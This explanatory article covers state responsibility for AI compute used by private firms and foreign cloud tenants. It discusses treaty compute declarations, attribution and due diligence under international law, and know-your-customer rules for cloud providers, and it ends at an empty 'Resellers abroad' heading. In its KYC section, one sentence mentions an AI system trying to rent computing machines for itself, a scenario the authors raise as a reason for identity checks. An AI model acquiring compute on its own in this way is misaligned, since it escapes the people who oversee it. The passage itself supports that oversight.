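# State responsibility for AI compute used by private firms and foreign cloud tenants

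## What a state declares and who uses the machines

State responsibility for AI compute concerns what a government must answer for when private companies and their domestic and foreign customers run AI on machines in its territory. "Compute" means processing power. For large AI systems, it comes from specialized chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Developers use these chips to train a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data until it performs well. Running the finished model for users, called inference, uses the same kind of chip.

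Private companies run most AI computing hardware and rent much of it out. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) say that many developers rent because data centers are very expensive to build and cost less per chip the larger they are. They also think compute is an unusually good target for AI regulation, because governments can detect, count and restrict access to chips much more easily than data or algorithms. Several proposals for international agreements on AI build on that idea and would require a compute declaration, a state's formal statement of how much AI computing capacity it has and, in some versions, how that capacity was used.

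### What a declaration would contain

One of the most detailed texts is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each state would submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a chip twice that fast counts as two. The register would give the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. States would have 120 days to produce it and would update it at least every 90 days.

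The draft addresses purpose in a separate article, which lists ways to check how chips are used. One is for the operator, the company that runs the data center, to declare its workloads. Inspectors could then rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), also separates ownership of compute from its use. Organisations that own or use large amounts of compute would declare both. The ownership declaration resembles a property register. The declaration of use is far more demanding because it would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, records of use and training code. Technical protections would let a verifier run tests on this material without taking it away.

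The main reason to ask a state what its chips are used for is that counting them reveals little about their use. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), require approval for runs above 10^22, and let companies keep serving existing models. A country with a thousand H100s could break that ban within a few months. Its chip register would look the same whether it had done so or had only served existing models to customers.

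Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion by logic. To confirm that all large-scale use complied with the rules, a verifier has to establish that the declared uses complied and that there were no undeclared ones. The verifier can't begin either check without a declaration of use.

Measuring instruments are also more useful with a list of declared work, but only if the list is complete. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a chip matches the job its operator declared. An agreement could require operators to declare every workload, the paper notes, and any other workload would then be an anomaly by rule. The check worked when its reference data covered every declared workload, but failed when one was missing, in some cases by raising alarms over honest work. Even a correct alarm would show only that the chip ran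 something that didn't match its declaration, possibly for an innocent reason such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan.

Secrecy is a serious objection to declarations of use. They would contain AI companies' most valuable property, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a rival learns much less from a list of buildings. A treaty could try to avoid the need for such declarations by limiting what chips can do. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on the connections between chips, so that they could run models but not easily train them. If the treaty's technical body still could not get enough assurance about how hardware was being used, the hardware would have to be switched off, so a state that could not explain a cluster might lose the use of it.

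States have long declared their weapons under arms control treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties listed their capital ships, and the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic arms. But those governments owned what they listed and commanded the people who used it. A government declaring AI chips would mostly list other people's property, and the draft treaty would leave large data centers in private hands.

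### What is in force in December 2026

No agreement publicly known to be in force requires a state to declare compute capacity or use. The texts by Scher and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues are proposals, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

Governments reached several other agreements on AI in 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that 29 countries had signed a treaty creating that body. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). Their presidents met again in November and, according to the US Treasury secretary,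 agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same month, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes as an effort against unauthorised transfer or misuse of the technology.

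The Paris Declaration of 9 November comes closer to the subject. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, but the United States and China did not. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent priorities and affirms that everyone in the AI industry is accountable according to their role. The signatories promise common methods of evaluating models and better reporting of incidents, but they do not commit to counting chips or accounting for their use. The evidence that the Shanghai treaty and the San Francisco Declaration lack such a commitment is weaker, because press reports of their general purpose do not rule out a reporting duty in the text.

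### From the state to the end user

Even if an agreement required states to declare how AI chips are used, the official who fills in the form may be separated by a chain of contracts from the person who knows what a chip was doing.

The state grants permits, levies taxes and can pass laws that compel companies to report, but it usually signs no contracts. The site owner, one level below, holds the land, the building and the grid connection, and sells space and power, typically for years at a time. The operator runs the data center and agrees to keep the machines powered, cooled and connected. It may own the chips or look after someone else's.

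A cloud provider then rents out computing capacity over a network, often by the chip-hour. Some of its customers are resellers, which commit to a block of capacity and sell it on under their own contracts. A tenant is the customer that pays for capacity to run its own work and decides what job to run. The end user pays the tenant for a product such as a chatbot or a translation service, and may not know where the hardware is.

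One company can fill several of these places. Some AI developers run their own data centers, and Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape oversight by describing its use as internal. At the other extreme, each place belongs to a different firm in a different country, and each firm has contracts only with its neighbours. Companies keep records under these contracts so they can send bills and manage their equipment. The records show megawatts, chip-hours or numbers of requests, but seldom what the computing was for, because nobody needs that to work out what the customer owes.

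US export controls already treat renting computing power as a form of access to the chip. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes US guidance to companies that export advanced chips. One warning sign in that guidance is a buyer that rents out computing and cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China, so the exporter has to ask about its customer's customers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. These are one country's controls on its own exports, and they create no duty to declare anything to other states.

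### Kinds of rental

"Renting compute" covers arrangements that leave very different people in charge of the machine.

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | Who decides what the chips run | Who shares the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site lease | A building or campus, or a large self-contained part of one | The customer | Nobody else |
| Bare metal | Whole machines without the provider's software layer | The customer | Nobody else on those machines |
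| Shared (multi-tenant) cloud | A portion of the provider's machines, kept separate by software | The customer, within limits the provider sets | Other customers |
| Hosted model | Answers from a model that is already running | The company hosting the model | Other users of the model |

Heim and colleagues draw their main distinction between the bottom row and the other three. They count a company as a compute provider if its customers can choose what to use the hardware for, and they exclude services that offer only a ready-made model. The same distinction is useful for a declaration. Someone who sends questions to a hosted model cannot use the chips to train a rival model, so the company hosting the model can describe the workload without asking each user what the answers were for. In the other three arrangements, the tenant chooses the job, and the provider can describe it only second-hand.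 A tenant can also host a model on rented machines and sell access to it, in which case the tenant is the one able to describe the workload.

The draft treaty has the operator declare the workloads. This works when a company runs its own models in its own building, but an operator with many tenants could declare only what its customers told it or what it could infer.

### From chips to operations

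Capacity is a rate, and a limit on training is a total, so a state needs a way to get from one to the other:

**FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that it achieves on a real job. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

Take 1,000 H100s for 90 days. Each has a peak of about 9.9×10^14 operations per second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation:

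1,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3×10^24 FLOP

That is three times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and about the amount they report for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025.

The total depends on the utilisation assumed. Scher and colleagues call 50% "realistic but optimistic"; at that rate the same machines perform nearly 4×10^24 operations, and at 20% they perform about 1.5×10^24. The total also depends on number format. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the total at 40% utilisation could be 6×10^24 if the machines use 8-bit numbers. To account for this, the draft treaty counts the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. The formula also doesn't show what the operations were for. A total of 3×10^24 might be one training run,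 three months of answers to customers, or a simulation unrelated to AI.

### The case of State A

State A is an imaginary country that has declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 3×10^27 operations in 90 days, a thousand times as many as in the worked example. One privately owned campus holds 100,000 of them, divided as follows.

| Part of the campus | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
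|---|---|---|
| Leased whole to one AI developer | 60,000 | about 1.8×10^26 |
| Sold as shared cloud | 25,000 | about 7.7×10^25 |
| Sold through a reseller in another country | 15,000 | about 4.6×10^25 |

Nobody is likely to dispute that the campus exists. Scher and colleagues judge that sites of this size are hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues warn, however, that determining how a data center is used is much harder than locating it, and the difficulty differs for each part of this campus.

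A single customer leases 60,000 of the chips and knows how they are used, though it may not want to tell State A. The 25,000 chips in the shared cloud might serve 2,500 customers with ten chips each or ten customers with 2,500 each. The difference matters because Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" use as thousands of chips over several months and treat a cluster as something a single entity controls. State A would have to know who the tenants were before it could say whether any of them met that definition. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem at registration because their 16-chip test is based on how the hardware is grouped or connected, regardless of who rents it, but the same problem arises when anyone asks about workloads.

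The 15,000 chips sold through the reseller are the smallest part of the campus but the hardest to explain. The paperwork inside State A may name only one foreign company, whose customers signed their contracts abroad, perhaps under know-your-customer rules (which require a company to establish who its customers are) that differ from State A's. Yet 15,000 H100-equivalents working together at 40% utilisation would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than two days.

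State A's government neither chose nor saw any of this work. International law does not automatically treat a private company's conduct as the state's own, though the state may still owe due diligence, the care it must take to prevent or stop harmful conduct by others. When the 90 days are up, another party to the agreement reads the register, which correctly lists the campus and its 100,000 H100-equivalents, and asks State A what those chips were used for last quarter.

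## When a state answers for what private companies do

Suppose a tenant on State A's campus has trained a model that the agreement bans. State A will reply that a private company did it, which is a serious defence in international law. The other party can then press its complaint in two ways. It can try to show that the company's conduct legally counts as State A's own, which is called attribution. Or it can accept that the conduct was private and argue that State A failed in its own duty to prevent or stop it, usually a duty of due diligence.

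### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers call the Articles on State Responsibility. The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's legal experts to write down and develop international law. Although the Articles are not a treaty, courts rely on most of them as a statement of custom, meaning the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to.

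Article 2 sets two conditions for a wrongful act. The conduct, which may be a failure to act, must be the state's, and it must breach an obligation the state owes. Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 are the most likely grounds for treating work in a data center as the state's conduct.

Article 4 covers the organs of the state, including ministries, armed forces, courts, regional governments and any other body that has this status under national law. Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) illustrate the limit with a railway company that has police powers. The company's conduct counts as an act of the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets.

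Under Article 8, a state answers for conduct that people carry out on its instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on control is Nicaragua v. United States, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, decided in 1986. Nicaragua wanted the United States to answer for abuses by the contras, a rebel army that the United States had financed, trained, armed and supplied. American officials had also helped to choose targets. The Court held that this involvement did not make the abuses American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States still lost much of the case, because arming and training the rebels was its own conduct and broke the rules on the use of force and intervention.

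In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found the effective control test too strict for organised armed groups. It preferred a test of "overall control", which does not require proof that the state controlled each operation. The ICJ considered overall control in its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment but kept the effective control test.

For compute, the operation is the job run on the chips. A claimant would have to connect the government to the particular training run. Showing that the government had general influence over the company that hosted it would not be enough.

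| Rule | Private cloud company | State-owned operator | Subsidised operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: organs of the state | Not an organ | Not an organ if it is a separate company; a computing center inside a ministry is one | Not an organ |
| Article 5: governmental authority | Only while it uses public powers, such as a legal power to seize customers' data | Only while it uses public powers, whoever owns the shares | Only while it uses public powers, which a grant does not confer |
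| Article 8: instructions, direction or control | If the government ordered the job or controlled it | If the government used its ownership to bring the job about | If the government used the terms of its funding to dictate the job |

A government can also be a tenant. When a defence ministry trains a model on rented machines, the training is the state's conduct under Article 4, whoever owns the hardware. The other tenants' computing jobs remain private conduct. Article 5 is harder to apply to a provider that checks its customers' identities because the law requires every provider to do so, but the provider is probably just obeying a regulation, as a shop does when it asks a buyer's age.

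### Why ownership and funding are not enough

Even when a government owns all of an operator's shares and appoints its board, the operator's conduct is generally not attributed to the state. According to the commentaries, international law generally treats companies as separate from the state, even those the state created by special statute. They cite a dispute in which a state-owned oil company had in effect seized another firm's property. The seizure was not attributed to the state because nobody proved that the state had used its ownership to direct it. Tribunals have held states responsible where the government did use its shareholding to get a particular result.

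So if State A owned the campus operator, ownership alone would not make it answerable for a tenant's banned training run, but it could be answerable if a minister instructed the board to host the run. The commentaries also make an exception for companies that are a mere device for fraud or evasion. A ministry that moved its own cluster into a shell company to keep it out of the declaration would be an obvious candidate for that exception.

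Subsidies are an even weaker basis for attributing conduct to the state. Cheap land, tax relief and a guaranteed power supply help a company build a data center, but they do not determine what its customers run there. The contras received far more direct support from the United States, and the International Court of Justice still did not attribute their abuses to it. But if a grant reserved a tenth of the chips for work that the government chose, those choices could make that work attributable to the state under Article 8, while the use of the rest remained private.

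The standard is rightly strict, because every company depends on the state for something. If permits, shares or grants were enough to make a state responsible, governments would answer for much of their national economies. But this also makes claims hard to prove. Some governments can get what they want from a company with a phone call, and the claimant has to prove the instruction when the people who know about it work for the state or the company.

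Article 11 could make a state answer for private conduct it had no part in, if the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The standard example is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The ICJ treated the militants' initial attack as private, though it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The Court treated the occupation as an act of Iran once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to prolong it.

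A government should not need to fear that listing a tenant's work in a compute declaration would make it responsible for that work. According to the commentaries, a state does not adopt conduct by acknowledging that it happened or, in general, by expressing approval of it. A declaration that a named company trained a model on 60,000 chips only reports a fact. A government would take a real risk, however, if it answered a complaint by calling the model a national project and continuing the work.

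### A duty to make the effort

Under a duty of due diligence, the state answers for its own conduct, and the company's conduct is not attributed to it. This is an obligation of conduct, so the state can meet it by making a proper effort, even if the harm occurs. Whether a state has met an obligation of result depends only on the outcome.

A training limit shows the difference. Suppose State A had promised that nobody in its territory would train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. If a tenant exceeded the limit despite competent inspections, State A would be in breach. If State A had instead promised to take all appropriate measures to prevent such training, the same violation would not put it in breach, though it probably would be if it had no inspectors.

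One of the first tests of this idea involved a private company with a foreign customer. In 1862 a shipyard at Birkenhead in England built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to raid United States merchant ships. Britain was neutral and had not ordered the vessel. In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, Britain and the United States agreed in advance on the rules for arbitrating the dispute (Ridings, *Due Diligence in International Law*, 2025). In 1872 the arbitrators found that Britain had not shown due diligence over the *Alabama* and two other ships, and awarded the United States $15.5 million.

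The ICJ later said more about what a proper effort involves in Pulp Mills (2010), where Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised private foreign companies to build on the river between the two countries. The Court held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with a degree of vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. It added that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border, and must monitor the project's effects after it opens.

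Argentina's pollution claim failed because it could not prove that the working mill had harmed the river. Its procedural claim succeeded because a 1975 treaty required Uruguay to notify the two countries' joint river commission before authorising the mills, and Uruguay had not done so in time. Uruguay therefore breached a duty to give information about private projects, even though those projects had not been proved to cause damage.

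In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the UN's law of the sea tribunal, dealt with a closer relationship between state and company. A private company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had sponsored a company. It could not have afforded to pay if the company caused damage, and it wanted to know whether it would have to.

The governing treaty requires sponsors to "ensure" that their companies comply with the rules. The Chamber read this as an obligation to use adequate means and do the utmost, not to guarantee compliance. A sponsor needs laws, regulations and active supervision of the company, and a contract alone is not enough. The sponsor is liable for its own failure to put these in place if that failure leads to damage, but it is not liable if the company breaks the rules despite them.

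Nauru's situation raised the question of whether a poorer sponsor could have lighter duties. The Chamber thought that some duties could vary with a state's capabilities, but it refused to let developing countries in general sponsor on easier terms. It warned that mining companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were lightest, which would spread "sponsoring States of convenience". A similar worry applies to compute, since operators can choose where to build and tenants can choose where to rent. The legal position differs, though, because sponsors volunteer under a treaty that defines their role, and no state sponsors a cloud tenant in this way.

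The ICJ's July 2025 climate opinion brought this reasoning closer to ordinary private business. The General Assembly's question, reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), asked about states that cause significant harm to the climate through "their acts and omissions". Private companies and households produce most greenhouse gases, so the Court had to consider omissions. It held that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The wrongful act is the state's failure to regulate, and the company's emissions are not attributed to the state.

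Subsidies therefore matter here in a way they did not for attribution. The Court included fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences among the ways a state may fail in its duty. Paying for a private activity does not make that activity the state's conduct, but the payment is state conduct and may show that the government encouraged an activity it should have restrained.

According to Ridings, the Court treated due diligence as a standard that varies with a state's circumstances and capabilities and changes with scientific and technological knowledge. It also called the standard "stringent", without explaining what that adds to ordinary due diligence. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had been more specific three weeks earlier. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the Inter-American Court listed laws states must pass on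 companies' conduct, including laws that require companies to look for risks themselves.

The climate and seabed opinions are advisory, so they do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but other courts give them great weight. The bigger doubt about applying them to AI is that all these rulings concern the environment, where the harm was physical and the duty to prevent it was already well established.

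### Whether the duty is general

Lawyers disagree about whether every state owes every other state due diligence over any private activity that might injure it. If such a duty existed, AI compute would need no special rule. McDonald (2019), a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argued that due diligence can only be a component of some specific rule, and that the effort required depends on that rule. On that view, asking whether a state showed due diligence over its data centers is meaningless until somebody identifies the obligation.

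The opposing view starts from the ICJ's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel*, which held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. If that is a free-standing duty, it could apply to data centers. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion did not settle the matter. *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026) notes that the Court connected environmental harm to the *Corfu Channel* principle but did not expressly address whether a broader duty covers other kinds of harm.

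The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a topic in May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer and member of the Commission, to lead the work. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, is mostly a survey running from the nineteenth century to climate and cyber law. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says the report acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes to look for elements common to different fields.

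The Commission debated the report from 30 June to 6 July, according to its bulletin for the *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*. In his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is an obligation in itself or belongs to the rules on responsibility. He suggested that the foundation could be a broad rule against allowing harmful activities within a state's jurisdiction, with the duty to prevent environmental harm as a specific version of that rule and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state had complied.

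Oyarzábal was also wary of using environmental law as a template for other fields. Most of the detailed practice comes from environmental law, and some of it may not transfer without distortion. The International Law Association had earlier set up a study group to see how far different fields understood due diligence in the same way (French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). According to Oyarzábal, the group ended because it lacked a workable method of comparing them, which gives some support to his caution.

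He thought nobody had yet drawn a clear line between what states owe and what private companies owe, and he was not sure anyone could. The Commission's guide to the topic, *Due diligence in international law*, still lists it as work in progress. Governments could respond when the General Assembly's legal committee took up the Commission's annual report in late October, but an agreed text is probably years away.

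### The disagreement over cyber operations

The closest test case for AI compute is the debate over cyber operations, where the harm also comes from privately owned computers and the person responsible may be abroad. *Due diligence*, a page by NATO's cyber defence research center (CCDCOE), collects governments' published positions. Supporters of a binding duty of due diligence include Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The African Union took the same view in 2024. Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have described it as a voluntary norm. They can cite a UN expert group that listed it among the voluntary norms of responsible behaviour in 2015.

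Israel explained its doubts most fully, arguing that in environmental law the state usually controls or at least oversees the source of the harm, such as a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. A large AI data center is like a power plant in that it stays in one place, needs permits and draws an enormous amount of electricity. But customers start its jobs remotely and the government does not see them, as in the rest of cyberspace. Israel's objection is therefore weak against a duty to know where the large data centers are, but much stronger against a duty to know what every tenant is doing.

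Even states that support a binding duty keep it narrow. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic apply it only when the other state suffers serious consequences, and Denmark excludes mere inconvenience. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway all deny that a state has to monitor everything on its networks, although Costa Rica expects reasonable vigilance and some basic protective measures, such as cybercrime laws and a national incident response team.

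The cyber positions seem to conflict with Pulp Mills, where the Court expected Uruguay to monitor private operators, but the cases differ in scale and in what the government knew beforehand. Uruguay had licensed a few identifiable plants with an obvious potential to pollute, while the cyber positions concern all the traffic in a country, nearly all of it harmless. By that logic, State A could owe some vigilance over a tenant it had reason to think was preparing a harmful operation, but it would not owe anyone a record of the other jobs on the campus.

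### What the duty could mean for compute providers

Due diligence varies with the circumstances. In *From Compute to Coercion* (2026), an abstract for a paper on "grey-zone" operations, Julian Luo tries to work out what it would require of a state that hosts AI data centers. Grey-zone operations are hostile acts, such as influence campaigns and surveillance, that stay below the level at which international law clearly forbids them. Luo worries that many small operations can together constrain another country's choices, and that the law usually responds only after the harm.

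Luo proposes that states carry out whatever due diligence they owe by regulating compute and cloud providers, but does not claim that international law binds the providers directly. Providers can identify customers, preserve records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in specific cases, and regulation could require measures like these. Regulation would be heavier where the possible harm is more severe or likely, where the risk is better known, and where the provider has more control over the infrastructure and more leverage over the customer or its workload.

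This gives a government a plausible list of measures that fits the Pulp Mills requirement of rules backed by supervision. But Luo writes of due diligence obligations "where applicable", which leaves the main dispute unresolved. If no customary duty covers a particular harm, the list is only good policy. The proposal also does not amount to a national account of compute, because providers would report only defined high-risk activity, which leaves out nearly everything that State A's tenants do.

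Private cryptocurrency mining is a close parallel. Companies fill warehouses with specialized chips that use large amounts of electricity, and the government may never have dealt with the owners. Under the 2001 Articles, the mining is not the state's conduct unless the government runs it, orders it or adopts it. After the 2025 climate opinion, the state may well owe due diligence over the emissions from generating the electricity. The same duty would apply if the warehouse held AI chips or an aluminium smelter, because it covers the emissions regardless of what the electricity is used for. No customary rule requires a government to tell other states how much cryptocurrency its miners produce.

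Mining also shows why the choice between conduct and result matters for computing. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance later estimated that about a fifth of the computing power behind Bitcoin was in China in January 2022, much of it presumably hidden. If China had promised other states that there would be no mining, it would have broken that promise, but if it had promised to take appropriate measures, the question would have been how hard its officials had looked for miners. Mining is easier to identify than AI work, because a Bitcoin mining chip can do little else, while an official who finds an H100 cannot tell from the chip alone what it is used for.

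### Why harmless use needs a treaty

All the customary duties described so far depend on harm to another state or a risk of it. The best argument for extending them to AI compute relies on the risk. The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are separate from the Articles on State Responsibility, cover lawful activities that carry a low probability of disastrous harm, and they require states to notify other states that may be affected. If training a very advanced model could cause a catastrophe, the 2001 articles arguably cover it.

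That argument has some force for the most dangerous training runs, although the articles cover only harm through physical consequences, and governments disagree about how dangerous training is. The argument doesn't apply to the rest of a data center's work. A translation service, a weather model and three months of chatbot answers injure no other state, so customary international law gives no state a right to be told about them. But a verifier needs to know about them to rule out undeclared work.

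A duty to account for harmless use therefore has to come from a treaty. Such a treaty also makes attribution much less important. If State A promises a quarterly account and sends nothing, the omission is its own ministry's, and Article 4 covers it. Nobody has to prove that State A controlled the tenants, and nobody has to prove damage unless the treaty requires it. The commentaries give the example of a treaty under which states agree to enact a uniform law. A state that doesn't enact it is in breach, even if no other party can point to a loss.

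State A could not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty either, under Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If its trade secrets law stops a cloud provider from handing over records, State A has to change the law or negotiate an exception before it signs. A treaty can also make states responsible for the private activity itself, as the Outer Space Treaty does, or require them to declare private facilities, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

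What State A then owes depends on the wording of its promise. Suppose it accounts for 85,000 of the campus's 100,000 H100-equivalents but cannot learn what the foreign reseller's customers did with the other 15,000. If it promised a complete account, it is in breach, however hard it tried. If it promised to take all appropriate measures to obtain one, the dispute will be about whether it required the reseller to keep and disclose records, and what it did when the records did not arrive. Drafters who want the stricter obligation should not rely on the word "ensure", which the Seabed Disputes Chamber read as requiring only best efforts.

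## Know-your-customer rules: who rented the chips

To explain the reseller's 15,000 chips, State A would need records that link each block of computing time to an identified customer. Banks have kept comparable records on their account holders for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which governments introduced to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money. A cloud company has little reason to collect as much if it only wants to be paid, so what State A can find out depends largely on what its law requires providers to ask and check.

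### The steps of a check

Suppose a company asks to rent 2,000 chips for three months in the shared part of State A's campus. A full check has seven steps, and each should leave a record that an official can request later.

| Step | What the provider does | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Asks for the company's name, address, registration, directors and means of payment | The customer's own answers, with a date |
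| Verify | Compares the answers with company registers, identity documents or other independent sources | A note of the sources and of any mismatch |
| Find the beneficial owner | Traces who ultimately owns or controls the company | An ownership chart that ends in named people |
| Screen | Compares the names with sanctions and export control lists | The date, the lists and any match |
| Monitor | Watches for changes in ownership, payment or the amount of computing | Bills, chip-hours, access logs and alerts |
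| Keep records | Stores the file for a fixed period | A file the state can obtain until the period ends |
| Report | Tells the government about defined customers or events | A copy outside the company's control |

Asking customers for information gives the provider only what they chose to disclose. Even false answers have some value, because State A can use them to show that the customer deceived the provider. The provider then checks whether the company exists and whether the person signing for it is authorized to do so. A company register can settle whether the company exists, but a stolen identity or a forged letter may get an unauthorized signer past the second check.

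Ownership is harder to establish. Many rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or otherwise has substantial control over it. Owners can easily stay below 25%. Five partners with 20% each do, as does someone who owns 40% of a holding company that owns half of the tenant, if the provider multiplies the two stakes (0.4 × 0.5 = 20%). The control test should catch such people, but applying it requires judgement, and the evidence is often in private contracts. Screening has a similar weakness, since a company formed last month appears on no list.

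For a compute declaration, monitoring is the most important know-your-customer step because it links a customer to an amount of compute. The customer's bills already show how many chip-hours it bought. State A would also need the file to show where the chips were, because one account may cover machines in several countries and State A's declaration covers only the machines in State A.

### A scheme for AI computing

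The United States took a first step toward such checks in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules for how cloud companies identify foreign customers. The order was about hacking, and Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, connect it to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks partly through cloud services. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how KYC could apply to the training of advanced AI, an idea Microsoft had also put forward.

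Their scheme sets a threshold for total operations, which they would initially place near the number used to train GPT-4, one of the most capable models of the time. A provider can calculate the total from chip-hours, without seeing the customer's code or data. The provider would receive warnings as a customer approached the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

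Above the threshold, the provider would obtain proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the owners' birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. The provider would keep records of refusals as well as sales, and report customers who fitted the government's "high-risk" profile, such as a company with unclear funding or one asking for far more computing than leading models need. Egan and Heim also considered an AI system trying to rent machines for itself, a kind of customer that banks never had to consider. A provider that deals only with verified legal entities would be harder for such a system to use.

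The burden of know-your-customer rules was expected to be light. Training runs large enough to reach the threshold cost tens of millions of dollars, so buyers usually had to negotiate with a sales team and book scarce chips in advance. Most other customers would use far too little compute to come near it.

That argument weakens if a treaty's limits are as low as those in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft bans training runs from 10^24 operations. A run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation and costs $1.4 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Runs need approval from 10^22 operations, which take about 7,000 chip-hours and cost $14,000, an amount a small company could afford. Enforcing those limits through KYC would mean checking many ordinary customers, more like the checks banks do.

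### The US proposal of January 2024

Three months after Egan and Heim's paper, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the 2021 order with President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would cover services that let customers run software of their choice on someone else's machines. These include shared cloud, bare metal and even free trials, but not services that offer only answers from a ready-made model.

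Each US provider would write its own customer identification program, within minimum standards. Commenters on an earlier notice had told the department that providers had no uniform practice but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. The rule would add a name, a postal address, the source of payment, a telephone number and the IP addresses the customer used to access the account. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

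The provider would then verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the 25% or substantial control test. It could choose its own methods if they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who each person was. Its program would have to state when it would refuse a customer it could not verify, allow temporary access, or close the account. It would keep the file for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Every year it would certify to the department that the program was up to date and disclose how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

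A country that copied this rule would still lack much of what a national account requires. The provider would collect the same details from American customers but would generally not have to verify them. This made sense in a measure against foreign hackers, but a domestic tenant can break a training limit just as easily. The two-year period is also short. If another government complained three years after a tenant closed its account, the provider could lawfully have destroyed the file.

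#### Resellers abroad

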